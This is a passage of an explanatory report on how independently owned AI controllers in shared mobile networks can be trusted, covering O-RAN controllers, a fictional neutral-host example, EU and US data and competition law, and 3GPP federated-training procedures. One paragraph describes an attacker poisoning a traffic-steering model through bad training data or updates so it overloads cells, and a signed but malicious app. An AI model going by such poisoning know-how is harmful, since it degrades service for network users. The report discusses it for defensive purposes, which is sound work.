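# Trust between independently owned AI controllers in shared networks: data sharing, federated training and checks on third-party models

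## Shared networks and the AI controllers that run in them

Mobile operators, the companies that run mobile networks and sell service on them, have long shared parts of those networks with their competitors. They also build their networks from several vendors' equipment and software. Trained models now make some of the decisions in these networks, such as which cell serves a phone, how much capacity a customer gets, and when a transmitter can sleep to save power. An AI controller is one of these models and the software around it. It either changes network settings itself or recommends changes to an engineer. In a shared network, one company can own the controller, another can own the cells it acts on, and two more may serve the customers whose calls depend on it. Each of the four relies on data, models and decisions that it cannot fully inspect. Trust here means that reliance, and the practical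 problem is to find out what evidence could justify it.

### The parts of a mobile network

A mobile network has a radio access network (RAN), a core and a management system. The RAN consists of the cells and base stations that connect phones to the rest of the network. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) describes the three units of a 5G base station. The radio unit, located by the antenna, sends and receives the signal. The distributed unit schedules transmissions for each time slot. The central unit opens and closes connections and handles encryption. When a phone moves out of a cell's reach, or when the cell fills up, the base station can hand the phone over to another cell. Traffic-steering software chooses when to hand a phone over and to which cell.

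The core network checks that a subscriber is genuine, opens the data session, looks up what the contract allows and carries the traffic out to the internet. An operator can also divide its physical network into slices, each reserved for services with their own performance targets. A business customer might get a slice with low delay and a guaranteed bit rate, while ordinary subscribers get whatever capacity is available.

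The 5G core has a dedicated component for models, the network data analytics function (NWDAF). It collects data from the core and produces analytics on performance, resource use and user behaviour, which other parts of the network can act on. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Research Report on Cross-domain AI*, divide it into one function that trains models and another that provides the analytics.

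The management system configures all this equipment, collects alarms and gathers key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measurements such as throughput, load or dropped calls. Most AI controllers take KPIs as input.

### Ways to share one

Operators share networks to different degrees. On a shared site, two operators mount their own antennas on one mast and split the rent, but their software stays separate. With shared cells, one set of radio equipment serves both companies' customers while each company keeps its own core network, and the companies may also pool their frequencies. Roaming needs no joint equipment. A customer who leaves the home operator's coverage uses another operator's network, which checks the customer's identity with the home operator's core. A neutral host is a company that owns network equipment and lets several operators use it, for instance in a stadium or in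 countryside where no single operator could recover the cost of building.

Under the network-sharing standard from 3GPP (2025), the body that specifies 4G and 5G systems, a master operator manages the settings of shared cells. The companies that use the cells are called participating operators. In one case from the standard, reproduced in iTecSpec's *Business level requirements*, two participating operators pool all their radio capacity. The master operator configures the base stations, which serve both companies' phones first come, first served. If a shared cell raises an alarm, the master operator informs both participants.

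This simplicity reduces companies' flexibility. In *Spectrum Sharing with Shared O-RU* (2023), O-RAN nGRG, a research group of the industry body O-RAN ALLIANCE, objected that such sharing leaves operators less room to differentiate their services and makes the equipment harder to upgrade. The group proposes sharing only the radio unit and letting each operator connect its own distributed unit to it. Katsis and colleagues describe a related arrangement, in which one operator hosts another's base-station software on its own servers. The host configures its software directly. The guest must send its configuration requests over a remote link, and applications on both sides check them against the service agreement before they take effect. Both companies keep their own controllers, but the guest's instructions still pass through the host's premises.

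### RICs, xApps and rApps

Self-organizing network (SON) software was tuning radio networks automatically before the current interest in AI. The operator set a performance target, and typically the equipment vendor's code in the base station worked out how to meet it. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gave the operator limited control over the method. Five operators formed the O-RAN ALLIANCE in 2018 to build a more open radio access network (RAN). Its Open RAN specifications define interfaces through which one supplier's software can read measurements from another supplier's base station and request changes to it.

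Such software runs on one of two types of platform called RAN intelligent controllers, or RICs. The non-real-time RIC belongs to the management system and hosts rApps, control applications that act on timescales longer than 1 second. They typically work at intervals of minutes to hours, according to RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025). The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, which act on timescales of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The base station's own scheduler handles anything faster. Researchers have proposed dApps, applications inside the base station that would act in under 10 milliseconds. They argue that a round trip to an outside controller can take longer than the scheduler has, and that some algorithms need raw radio samples that the RIC cannot obtain.

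Traffic steering can use both an rApp and an xApp. The rApp analyzes load trends across many cells and creates a load-balancing policy, which the non-real-time RIC sends to the near-real-time RIC over the A1 interface. An xApp in the near-real-time RIC uses the policy and current radio measurements to pick a handover target for an individual user. It sends the request to the base station over the E2 interface, and the base station carries out the handover. The management system collects the resulting KPIs so the operator can judge whether to change the policy or the model.

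I et al. add that if the model, the RIC and the radio equipment come from different suppliers, the operator also has to verify the environment in which the model runs and establish which version is in use after an update or a rollback. This requirement largely does not arise in a single-vendor network.

### What operators actually run in 2026

Of these applications, rApps have reached commercial networks. xApps remain mostly in laboratories and test networks, and dApps are a research proposal.

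The clearest commercial case is AT&T, which put a third-party rApp into its live network in July 2025 through Ericsson's automation platform. Viavi Solutions developed the rApp (Lu, 2025, *AT&T tests open RAN maturity with third-party rApp deployment*), so the network, the platform and the application have three different owners. By March 2026, AT&T had completed more than half of the radio replacement that prepares its network for open interfaces (Converge Digest, 2026, *AT&T Passes 50% Milestone in Open-Capable RAN*). Rakuten Mobile in Japan had earlier used RIC applications to cut energy use per cell by about 17% in its live network (SNS Telecom & IT, 2024).

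*How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026) reports a survey of 50 large operators carried out in January 2026. An engineering lead at a North American operator said that automation and rApps ran there around the clock. When a site fails, the system tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to fill the gap, and staff let it do so. Most of the industry is less advanced. 58% of the operators surveyed placed themselves at level 2 of the industry's autonomy scale, which means partial autonomy, and many still left development to their established vendors. They expected a large shift within two to five years towards a mix of third-party and in-house rApps. Ericsson, which sells a platform for rApps, commissioned the study, so the forecasts deserve more caution than the description of the present.

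*Open RAN Operator Survey* (Brown, 2026) found that 13% of respondents worked for operators that were actively deploying Open RAN architecture and interfaces in production. Large networks that mix many vendors' parts were still uncommon. Suppliers sponsored this survey too and helped write the questions, which makes the low figure more believable. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry group, says in *Multiple operators are “getting their hands dirty” deploying O-RAN-based networks!* (2026) that operators often start with a few vendors and expand gradually.

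Tēral Research's *The transition from AI-powered C-SON to Non-RT RIC* (2025) put SON, the older software, at 91% of RAN automation sales for 2024. The move away from SON has since sped up, and RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (2026) carried a forecast that spending on RIC platforms, the management software around them and their applications will grow by 40% a year through 2030.

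AI is also used in the RAN in other ways. AT&T and Verizon reported gains in throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage from AI-based features (Tomás, 2026, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*). A more ambitious design, AI-RAN, runs radio processing and other AI work on the same computers, but it is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, SoftBank's plans covered a handful of sites, according to *AI-RAN Reality Check* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2026). In September, Orange was preparing to test Nokia's version in its live network (Blackman, 2026, *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing*).

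There is less evidence on xApps. According to I and colleagues, RICs, with their rApps and xApps, are in operator labs and research testbeds. AT&T's live rApp shows that this is out of date for rApps, but it seems about right for xApps. SNS Telecom & IT found that the first commercial contracts concentrated on the non-real-time RIC, and researchers are still establishing how a model performs under an xApp's deadline. *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026), for example, deployed AI inside an xApp to measure its performance.

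### Four companies in one rural district

In an example with fictional companies, neither of two operators, A and B, can justify building its own network in a rural district. A neutral host, D, owns the cells there and sells capacity on them to both. D also runs a near-real-time RIC with a traffic-steering xApp that it bought from vendor C. The parts all follow the published architecture, but the arrangement is somewhat ahead of commercial practice because it lets a third-party xApp move paying customers' phones between cells.

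The xApp's model forecasts each cell's load from recent measurements. If the forecast shows a cell filling up, the xApp selects phones that a less busy neighbouring cell could serve and asks the base station to hand them over. Most neighbouring cells belong to D, but some at the border of the district belong to A's or B's own network. D's RIC has no connection to those cells, so it depends on A and B to send their load figures.

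| Company | What it can see | What it can change | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators A and B (each) | Its own customers, core and border cells; whatever KPIs D passes on about the shared cells | Its own core and border cells; the load figures it sends to D; the priorities it negotiates with D | Rural coverage without building it; an edge over its rival if its own customers get the emptier cells |
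| Neutral host D | Radio measurements for every phone on its cells; both operators' load; each request the xApp makes | Cell settings; which applications run on the RIC and what they may touch | Fees from A and B; more traffic from the same equipment |
| Vendor C | The model and its training data; the measurements D lets the xApp read, if D allows them to leave the RIC | The model, through updates; through the xApp, which cell serves a phone | Licence fees; live data with which to improve a product it also sells elsewhere |

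D can see two competitors' traffic but cannot inspect the model that moves it. C can inspect that model, but D decides how much of the network C sees. A and B have the least say over the xApp, although they are the ones who suffer dropped calls and lose customers when a handover goes wrong.

### Four questions about trust

Whether A's engineers can trust this arrangement depends on four questions: whether the other party is who it says it is and is allowed to act as it does, whether its data are true, whether its model behaves well, and whether it will keep what it learns confidential. Each question needs its own evidence, and a yes to one does not answer the others.

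Cryptography is most useful for verifying identity and authority. D can check C's digital signature on the xApp and refuse to run anything without one. But Katsis and colleagues stress that a signature authenticates only the origin of the software, so D could still install a harmful xApp that C had signed. They cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders inserted malicious code before the build and signing steps, so the compromised product carried a valid signature.

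An xApp can make bad decisions even if the load figures from A and B are exact. Katsis and colleagues give the example of a traffic-steering xApp whose model an attacker has poisoned, that is, corrupted through bad training data or bad updates. The model forecasts congestion in lightly loaded cells despite accurate measurements, so the xApp moves phones into cells that are already full, which can then fail. A model can also err without being attacked. When someone repeatedly cuts the power to an unprotected radio unit, the measurements accurately record the resulting bursts of handovers, but a detection model can misread the pattern if its training included nothing like it.

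A model can work well even if its owner misuses the data it handles. C's xApp might steer traffic well for years while C copies the measurements it reads. Those measurements would show where A's customers gather and at what hours A runs short of capacity. B would like to know this, and C may well sell to B elsewhere. A test of steering quality would not catch the copying, because the handovers would be the same either way. The copying is also harder to spot because some data leaves legitimately. Li and colleagues describe an interface, Y1, through which a near-real-time RIC can supply analytics to recipients outside the operator's trust domain.

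A company can also protect other companies' data and still be untruthful about its own. B might keep every figure it receives from D confidential but overstate the load on its own border cells, so that D's cells go on carrying B's customers. In SNS JU's *AI/ML Frameworks for smart networks and services*, European 6G research projects name trust and privacy together as one difficulty in training models on network data. In B's case the two conflict, because D has less to check B's figures against when B discloses less about its cells. The same conflict arises in federated learning, in which companies keep their data and exchange only model updates, because companies cannot check data that others keep private.

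## Deciding what data may leave each company

D's xApp needs load figures from A's and B's border cells to steer phones well at the edge of the district. C would like live measurements to improve its model, and the companies may later want to train a model together. Before any of this starts, A has to decide which data may leave, who may receive them and for what purpose. From here on, we assume the district is in the European Union and mention US rules where the differences matter.

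### Sorting the data

A begins with a list of the fields each company wants. For each field it notes the time interval, the area one figure covers, the recipient and the purpose. "Measurements for traffic steering" is too vague an entry, because it could mean the signal strength of each phone every second or the average load of a cell every quarter of an hour, and different laws apply to the two. A then works through the same questions for every field:

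1. Could the recipient, or anyone likely to get the data from the recipient, single out a person? If so, data protection law applies.
2. Did the network produce the data while carrying a communication, or do they show where a phone is? Then telecoms privacy law applies too, and it is often stricter.
3. Would the data help a rival predict A's capacity, prices or plans? That is a matter for competition law.
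4. Will anyone abroad receive the data or open them remotely?
5. Do the data contain another company's secrets, or would they help an attacker?

If every answer is no, the companies can settle the matter by contract. If any answer is yes, A can usually still share the data, but only under conditions such as consent, anonymisation or a restricted purpose.

| Data | Typical content | Starting position in the EU |
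|---|---|---|
| Subscriber records | Names, phone numbers, contracts | Permitted on conditions that a joint AI project rarely meets |
| Traffic and location data | Which phone connected, when and through which cell | Forbidden for most purposes beyond carrying and billing the communication, unless anonymous or with consent |
| Per-device measurements | Signal strength, throughput and delay of one phone | Permitted on conditions; often traffic data as well |
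| Cell-level KPIs | Load and dropped calls per cell | Left to contract if each figure covers enough phones, but competition law limits sharing with rivals |
| Configuration | Antenna tilt, transmit power, lists of neighbouring cells | Left to contract, within security and competition law |
| Fault logs | Alarms, crash reports, traces | Left to contract once subscriber identifiers are out |
| Trained models and updates | Parameters or gradients | Depends on the training data and on what an outsider could extract |

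Most lines in a fault log concern equipment, but the trace of a failed call can contain a subscriber's identity. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats all of a mixed dataset as personal data unless the company handles the parts separately. A should therefore remove these traces before it exports the log.

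The last question needs care even when the companies have a contract. EU law protects a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so A could weaken its own claim by sending out configuration files without a confidentiality agreement. Some settings may also be trade secrets belonging to C or an equipment vendor, which A has no right to pass on.

### The same record can be personal for one company and anonymous for another

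The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to process such information is a data controller, a term unrelated to AI controllers. A data controller needs a legal basis for the processing, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not override. A company that processes the information only on a data controller's instructions is a processor.

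In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided EDPS v SRB, a dispute about coded comments that a banking authority had passed to a consultancy. The court held that whether data are personal can depend on who holds them, which Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls a relative approach. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation apply this approach generally. If only A can connect a record to a customer, the record is personal for A and may be anonymous for C. The chance that C identifies someone must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, so details may still change.

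This gives A a limited way to share data. If C analyses the records on A's behalf, the test is whether A can identify anyone, so the records are personal data for C too. If C instead uses them to improve a product it sells elsewhere, it acts for its own purposes, and the test is whether C can identify anyone. If it can, it needs its own legal basis. Even if it cannot, but is reasonably likely to pass the data to a company that may have the means to identify people, the EDPB treats the data as personal for that transfer, and indirectly for C as well.

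A clause in which the recipient promises not to re-identify anybody can only supplement technical measures. The EDPB does not accept it as equivalent to a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. If A collects personal data directly from people, it must tell them who will receive the data, even if the recipient cannot identify them, as the court held in EDPS v SRB. A also needs a legal basis for anonymising the data, because anonymising is itself processing.

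Under the guidelines, data count as anonymous if they pass three tests: no combination of values is unique to one person, nobody can link records to information about the same person elsewhere, and nobody can draw a specific conclusion about a person that depends on that person's data. A can check the third by running the same inference on a version of the data without the person's records. If it works equally well, the conclusion came from general patterns. Data that fail any of the tests need closer analysis.

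Rural cells make the tests harder to pass because a cell may serve only one phone at three in the morning, and its average throughput is then that phone's throughput. Combining totals can also expose individuals. If D reports 14 phones on a cell and A reports that 13 are its own, B has one customer there. A should merge or drop intervals with too few phones. The GDPR sets no minimum number, so A has to choose one and test it.

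A should plan on the current definition of personal data. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow it, but the member states' governments agreed in October 2026 to keep it, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had no position at that point, and its negotiations have since paused, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business association.

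### Traffic and location data have stricter rules

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, amended in 2009 and applied through national law, adds rules for telecoms companies. It defines traffic data as any data that a network processes to carry a communication or to bill for it. This includes a phone's location when the network needs it for transmission, so a record of the serving cell is usually traffic data.

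Under Article 6, an operator must erase or anonymise traffic data once it no longer needs them for transmission. It may keep them for billing and, with consent, for marketing and extra services. Only people acting under the operator's authority may handle the data, for tasks such as billing, traffic management and fraud detection. Article 9 covers location data beyond what transmission requires. An operator may process these data only if they are anonymous, or with consent for a service that needs them. It cannot rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR instead.

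Steering a phone to another cell is traffic management, so D's xApp can use the phone's current cell and signal strength to do it. Keeping the same measurements for a year to train C's next model is much harder to justify. A could argue that a steering model needs past measurements to work, but anonymising the records or obtaining consent is safer. The directive also protects subscribers that are companies. If a factory is the only customer on a slice, that slice's traffic figures describe the factory's communications, even though they don't identify any person.

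In the US, section 222 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 222) instead protects "customer proprietary network information", which includes the location, destination, technical configuration and amount of use of a customer's telecommunications service. Without the customer's approval, a carrier may use or disclose individually identifiable information of this kind only to provide that service or services necessary to it, apart from listed exceptions such as billing and fraud prevention. A carrier generally needs express prior authorisation to disclose a mobile user's call location. Carriers have more freedom with aggregate information from which they have removed individual identities and characteristics.

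Section 222 also protects carriers from one another. A carrier that receives another carrier's proprietary information in order to provide a telecommunications service may use it only for that purpose and not for its own marketing. In a US version of the example, that would bar B from using what it learned through the shared network to market to A's customers. But the section applies to telecommunications services, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the rules that had classified broadband as one. Its protection is therefore more certain for voice calls than for mobile data.

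### Can RAN data count as non-personal?

Adharapurapu, Shah and colleagues (2026), engineers from Rakuten, Nokia and Qualcomm, limit their *Research Report on Data Privacy-Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* to "sensitive non-personal data", in which they include network metrics, location patterns and device-specific performance data. If that label is right, A could skip most of the privacy questions for anything that comes from a base station.

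The core network, not the RAN, manages subscriber records, so a vendor with a table of temporary identifiers and signal strengths does not have the customer register that would turn them into names. After EDPS v SRB, that vendor can reasonably argue that the table is anonymous in its hands. In a comparable example from the EDPB's draft, a hospital sends extracts that do not identify patients to an independent research institute, and whether the data is anonymous is judged from the institute's position. Antenna settings, and load averaged over many phones, are clearly not personal data.

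In the same O-RAN report, Adharapurapu and colleagues raise the strongest objection to sharing data on the movements of individual phones. They warn that throughput, delay and mobility data, combined with cell identity and time of day, can reveal one user's movements, which an insider could match to social media check-ins or a known home and workplace. The report later describes O-RAN data as including personal information subject to the GDPR. A 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues supports the warning. They examined fifteen months of records on 1.5 million mobile customers and found that four points, each giving a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of them.

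The label also relies on too narrow an idea of identification. For the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. In one of its examples, an advertising company knows website visitors only by pseudonyms derived from their devices, but they are still identifiable to it. A traffic-steering xApp picks out one device and moves it, which on a literal reading is already identification, at least when the device is a person's phone rather than an electricity meter. A defender of the label could answer that a short-lived radio identifier and a brief handover have no real effect on anyone. That answer is plausible for data the xApp discards within seconds, but weak for data that C stores.

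"Location patterns" might also mean a map of how many phones are in each area, which can be anonymous if each area has enough phones. Adharapurapu and colleagues leave a full legal analysis to a separate study, so their label is best read as limiting what their paper covers. A should not cite the label as a reason to export per-phone data.

The report also proposes converting data into images before sharing them. Software scales each number between a minimum and a maximum, turns the result into a pixel colour and keeps the information needed to reverse the process. The report claims that recipients can learn nothing private while the method stays secret. This overstates the protection, because scaling mostly preserves the differences between values. A phone with a unique pattern of measurements generally still has a unique row of pixels, and A can still reverse the conversion. A should count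 the images as personal data if the original table was personal data.

### When a trained model is itself personal data

A model can retain information about the people in its training data. Ireland's privacy regulator asked the EDPB whether such a model is personal data, and the board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about those people from the model itself or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. The assessment has to consider every means that the model's owner or another person is reasonably likely to use. The opinion does not cover models trained without personal data, such as one trained only on antenna settings.

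Who can access a model affects how much testing it needs. The EDPB contrasts a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, with one that only a company's employees can use. A model shared among A, B, C and D falls between the two, so A cannot rely on tests designed for a model that only its own staff can access.

The opinion includes models that will be trained further, so the same test seems to apply to a model update in federated learning, though this is an inference. An update may be less likely to pass the test than the finished model, because it can reflect one company's customers over a short period and the aggregator can examine its numbers directly. Keeping the raw data inside the company therefore does not settle the legal question. Unless tests show that an update reveals nothing about individuals, A should apply the same legal-basis, contract and transfer checks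 to it as to other personal data. The combined model may pass later even if individual updates fail.

A company D that deploys company C's model has a duty as well. If the model retains personal data, D should make an appropriate assessment of whether C trained it lawfully. The EDPB lists the source of the data and any infringement found by a regulator or court as factors to consider, and it expects a more detailed assessment where the risks are higher. If the model is anonymous and its operation involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and unlawful training does not make that use unlawful. D therefore has a practical reason to ask C for its extraction tests, which help show whether the model retains personal data.

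### Sending data abroad

Under the GDPR, personal data may leave the European Economic Area if the Commission has found the destination's protection adequate or if the companies adopt safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Narrow exceptions also exist. Since the Court of Justice's Schrems II judgment of 2020, companies relying on such clauses must also check whether the destination's laws, including those on government access, undermine them. Remote access counts as a transfer, so the rules apply if one of C's support engineers logs in to D's RIC from another continent and can see per-phone measurements, even if nobody copies a file.

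Companies that use technical protections must still decide what data may leave. Adharapurapu and colleagues note that companies must assess the destination's law even if they use encryption that allows computing on encrypted data, and that federated learning can satisfy data-localisation rules while its updates leak information. The EU guarantees free movement of non-personal data within its borders but not beyond them, so trade-secret and export-control law can still restrict what A exports.

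Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has prohibited or restricted deals that give China, Russia and several other countries, or companies tied to them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans, even if the data are anonymised or encrypted. Precise location data count as bulk when they cover more than 1,000 US devices. The rule exempts deals that are an ordinary part of providing telecommunications services, but training a vendor's model might not qualify.

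### What rivals may learn from each other

Sharing a load figure can be unlawful even if the figure is perfectly anonymous. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, and rivals can breach it just by exchanging information. In its 2023 horizontal guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission says it may treat the exchange of certain information, including current capacity, demand forecasts and future strategy, as anticompetitive without proof of any effect. Sharing old or aggregated figures carries less risk.

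The current load on A's border cells is similar to capacity information. If B knew where A ran short of capacity each evening, it could target its advertising there or delay an upgrade because A was no threat. Sending the figures through D does not solve the problem by itself, because the guidelines also cover indirect exchange through a third party, including through a shared algorithm. A model trained on both operators' data could be such a channel if B could query it about A's cells.

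The guidelines recognise that network sharing can lower costs and extend coverage, and they do not treat it as suspect in itself. They set minimum conditions for an agreement to look unlikely to harm competition. Operators should keep control of their own core networks, retail and wholesale businesses and spectrum strategies, and remain free to build and upgrade alone. They should also exchange only the information that the sharing strictly requires, and have barriers to prevent any other exchange. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, because the Commission also looks at the depth of sharing, the area covered and the market.

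The Commission applied this thinking in Czechia. T-Mobile and O2, the two largest operators, shared their 2G, 3G and 4G networks everywhere except Prague and Brno, an area with about 85% of the population. CETIN, an infrastructure company, ran O2's side of the network. The Commission worried mainly that the arrangement discouraged each operator from investing alone, but also about information passing between them. In 2022 it closed the case without finding an infringement, after the companies made binding commitments to modernise the network, base the charges for one-sided upgrades on cost, and limit information exchange to what running the shared network required, with controls on what passed through CETIN.

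D's position is similar to CETIN's because it sees both rivals' traffic. It should store A's and B's figures separately, and staff who negotiate with one operator should not have access to the other's figures. The guidelines describe a related safeguard called a clean team, a small group with no commercial role that handles sensitive information under confidentiality rules.

### AI in critical infrastructure

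The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on high-risk AI systems. These systems include those intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public mobile networks. The recitals describe a safety component as one that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but is not necessary for the system to function. They exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

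C's steering xApp probably falls outside, because its purpose is to improve performance. A model that detects fire in an equipment room is closer to the recitals' examples. A controller that keeps emergency calls working after a power failure is more debatable. The answer depends on the intended use, so C and D should write it down and revisit it if they give the xApp a new task.

The provider of a high-risk system has to document where the training data came from and how it prepared the data, so C would need that information from A. The company using the system must keep the system's logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A log of which phones the system moved would probably contain traffic data, so D could not simply keep everything.

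These high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that it entered into force on 27 July. ComplexDiscovery gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in the listed high-risk areas, which include critical infrastructure. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028.

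### What A may give B, C and D

A's answers for the rural district could look like this. They assume that D carries A's traffic under A's authority and that C supports the xApp but has no contract with A's customers.

| A's data | To B, a rival operator | To C, the model's vendor | To D, the neutral host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber records | Nothing | Nothing | Only the identifiers and service priorities needed to connect A's customers |
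| Traffic and location data | Nothing for this project; roaming and its billing have separate terms | Nothing that identifies a phone; anonymised extracts after testing | What D needs to carry and steer traffic; D then deletes or anonymises it |
| Per-device measurements | Nothing | Use inside D's RIC for steering; no copies and no product development without a separate legal basis | Measurements for phones that D's cells serve or could take over |
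| Cell-level KPIs | Old figures averaged over many cells, after a competition check | Figures with small counts removed, for the agreed model only | Current load of border cells, for handovers only and hidden from B |
| Configuration | Border settings needed to prevent interference | Settings the model uses, under a confidentiality agreement | Border settings needed for handovers |
| Fault logs | Notice of faults that affect B's customers | Extracts without subscriber identifiers | Alarms that affect the shared service |
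| Trained models and updates | The combined model, if tests show that it reveals neither A's customers nor its capacity | Only under a licence and after extraction tests | Updates, if D is the aggregator, with the safeguards for personal data unless tests clear them |

The border-cell load needs the most thought, because D needs it and B should not see it. A could send raw traffic volumes, a percentage of capacity in use, or a message that a cell can take ten more phones. The message reveals the least about A's business and is probably enough for a handover, but it also gives D the least information for detecting whether A is understating its spare capacity. A and D could agree to use the message for everyday steering and have an independent auditor compare it with the raw counters afterwards. The auditor would need to be bound by the same confidentiality terms as D and have no commercial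 role at either operator.

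## Choosing a way to train together without pooling data

Under A's terms, C gets no copies of per-phone measurements, and B sees almost none of A's data. C's model still has to forecast load on cells that were not in its training data, so the companies need a way to train it without moving the raw data. They can choose among five arrangements, which differ in what the companies exchange and in whether they still depend on each other after training.

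### Five arrangements

The simplest way is for C to train a model on data it already has and send D the finished model as a file. D can then examine the architecture and parameters, unless C protects the file. C learns nothing about D's network, but the model doesn't benefit from D's data.

When two companies' models must work together, one company can create training data for the other. It runs its own model on many inputs and sends the inputs with the matching outputs to the other company, which trains its model on these pairs. The recipient never sees the sender's architecture, but the pairs reveal how the sender's model behaves and may include real measurements.

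The companies can also each train their own model to work with a reference model that a standards body publishes. They disclose nothing to each other this way, although every competitor can study the reference model.

Horizontal federated learning suits companies that hold the same kinds of measurement about different cells or customers. A, B and D all record load per cell, so each can train the same forecasting model on its own cells and send model updates to an aggregator. The aggregator sees each company's updates, and every participant gets a full copy of the combined model. The participants normally need identical model designs, because the aggregator combines the parameters one by one. *Communication-Efficient and Interoperable Distributed Learning* (Krouka and Bennis, 2025) relaxes this requirement. Each participant splits its model at a layer whose output has an agreed size and shares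 only that layer's outputs. In their experiments, this needed less communication than federated learning, and training stayed stable across different designs.

Vertical federated learning is for companies that hold different data about the same users. For instance, D has a phone's signal strength and A has the customer's contract. Each company trains a partial model on its own data and sends the model's outputs for each user to the aggregator, which combines them into a prediction and sends back corrections. The companies must first match their records, which reveals which users they share unless they do the matching cryptographically. Because neither company ends up with a complete model, they need each other for every later prediction. A and B compete for customers and share few of them, so vertical training would help them little.

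### What 3GPP provides in the core network

3GPP has procedures for three of these arrangements, built around the NWDAF in the 5G core. 3GPP's *6.2A Procedure for ML Model Provisioning*, from Release 18, covers finished models. The NWDAF's analytics function requests a model for particular analytics and can specify an area, a slice, a time period and a desired accuracy. The training function checks whether an existing model is suitable and trains further if not. It replies with an address for downloading the file and can limit the period and area for which the model is valid.

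For horizontal training, the current procedure is in ETSI's *Network Data Analytics signalling flows* (2026), the European standards body's edition of a 3GPP specification:

1. The aggregator looks up candidate participants in the network's register of functions and asks them to join. Each candidate checks that it meets the requirements and can download any model offered, then decides under its operator's policy.
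2. The aggregator requests training and can set a deadline.
3. Each participant collects data from its part of the network, trains the model and reports the result with a measure of its performance. If a participant warns that it will be late, the aggregator can extend the deadline or let it skip the round.
4. The aggregator combines the reports, typically by averaging, and sends the result back for another round.
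5. Training ends after a set number of rounds or when the error falls below a threshold. The function that ordered the model can also stop it early.

Participants can leave partway through, and the aggregator can remove one without giving a reason. The procedure covers NWDAFs in different areas, not different companies, so two operators using it would have to add their own terms on liability, confidentiality and exit. They should also record where each model came from. According to 3GPP's *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024), a Release 19 draft, the analytics function has no information on whether federated learning produced the model it receives. An engineer who relies on that model therefore cannot assume that only their own company contributed to it.

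Release 19 adds vertical training and opens it to application functions, which are servers outside the NWDAF that run services such as video or navigation. An application the operator does not trust must communicate through a gateway. Either an NWDAF or an application can be the aggregator. Before training, the parties check that they can work together, align their records so they all train on the same users, and may negotiate which features (input variables) to use. During training, the aggregator combines the parties' intermediate results and returns gradient or loss information, which each party uses to update its own partial model. According to draft text from 3GPP, the rounds repeat until training converges. Each party then stores its partial model under a shared identifier, which the aggregator uses to call on all of them for predictions.

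In the 2024 draft, 3GPP limited vertical federated training to a single operator's network. Operator A could train with a video service whose customers are on A's network, but not with a neighbouring operator across their two core networks. 3GPP's Release 20 architecture lists services for applications acting as aggregators and as participants.

### The field that vendors fill in themselves

A request for a finished model can include "ML Model Interoperability Information", such as the model's file format and the software environment it needs. 3GPP treats the content of this field as vendor-specific. It does not specify the encoding, format or values, and leaves vendors to agree on them if they want to share models.

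The standard therefore delivers a model to the recipient but does not ensure that the recipient can use it. Suppose A's analytics function comes from one vendor and its training function from another. The requested file arrives but may not load because it needs a different software version. A would notice that failure. A worse case is a model that loads but is built to take cell load as a fraction between 0 and 1, while A's system supplies a percentage. The model then produces forecasts that look normal but are wrong.

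Vertical training has a similar gap. Participants register an interoperability indicator, and only those with the same indicator can understand each other's feature labels and settings. 3GPP's 2024 draft standardised no feature labels, so their meaning also depends on private agreement. One proposal to 3GPP would have included a list of permitted vendors in the interoperability information. Such a list would determine who may take part, but the vendors would still have to agree on what the data mean.

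An operator that wants to share models between vendors should put the missing content in the contract. The contract needs to specify the file format and software version; the name, unit, order and time interval of every input; the scaling constants; the treatment of missing values; and the meaning of each output. The sender should also supply a few test inputs with the expected outputs, so the recipient can check the whole chain before using the model. Ten vendors would need 45 such agreements if every pair made its own. An operator can avoid this work by buying both functions from one vendor, which gives established suppliers an advantage. The rural district would need such a contract in any case, because C's xApp runs on a RIC, which the NWDAF procedures do not cover.

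### Two models that have to match

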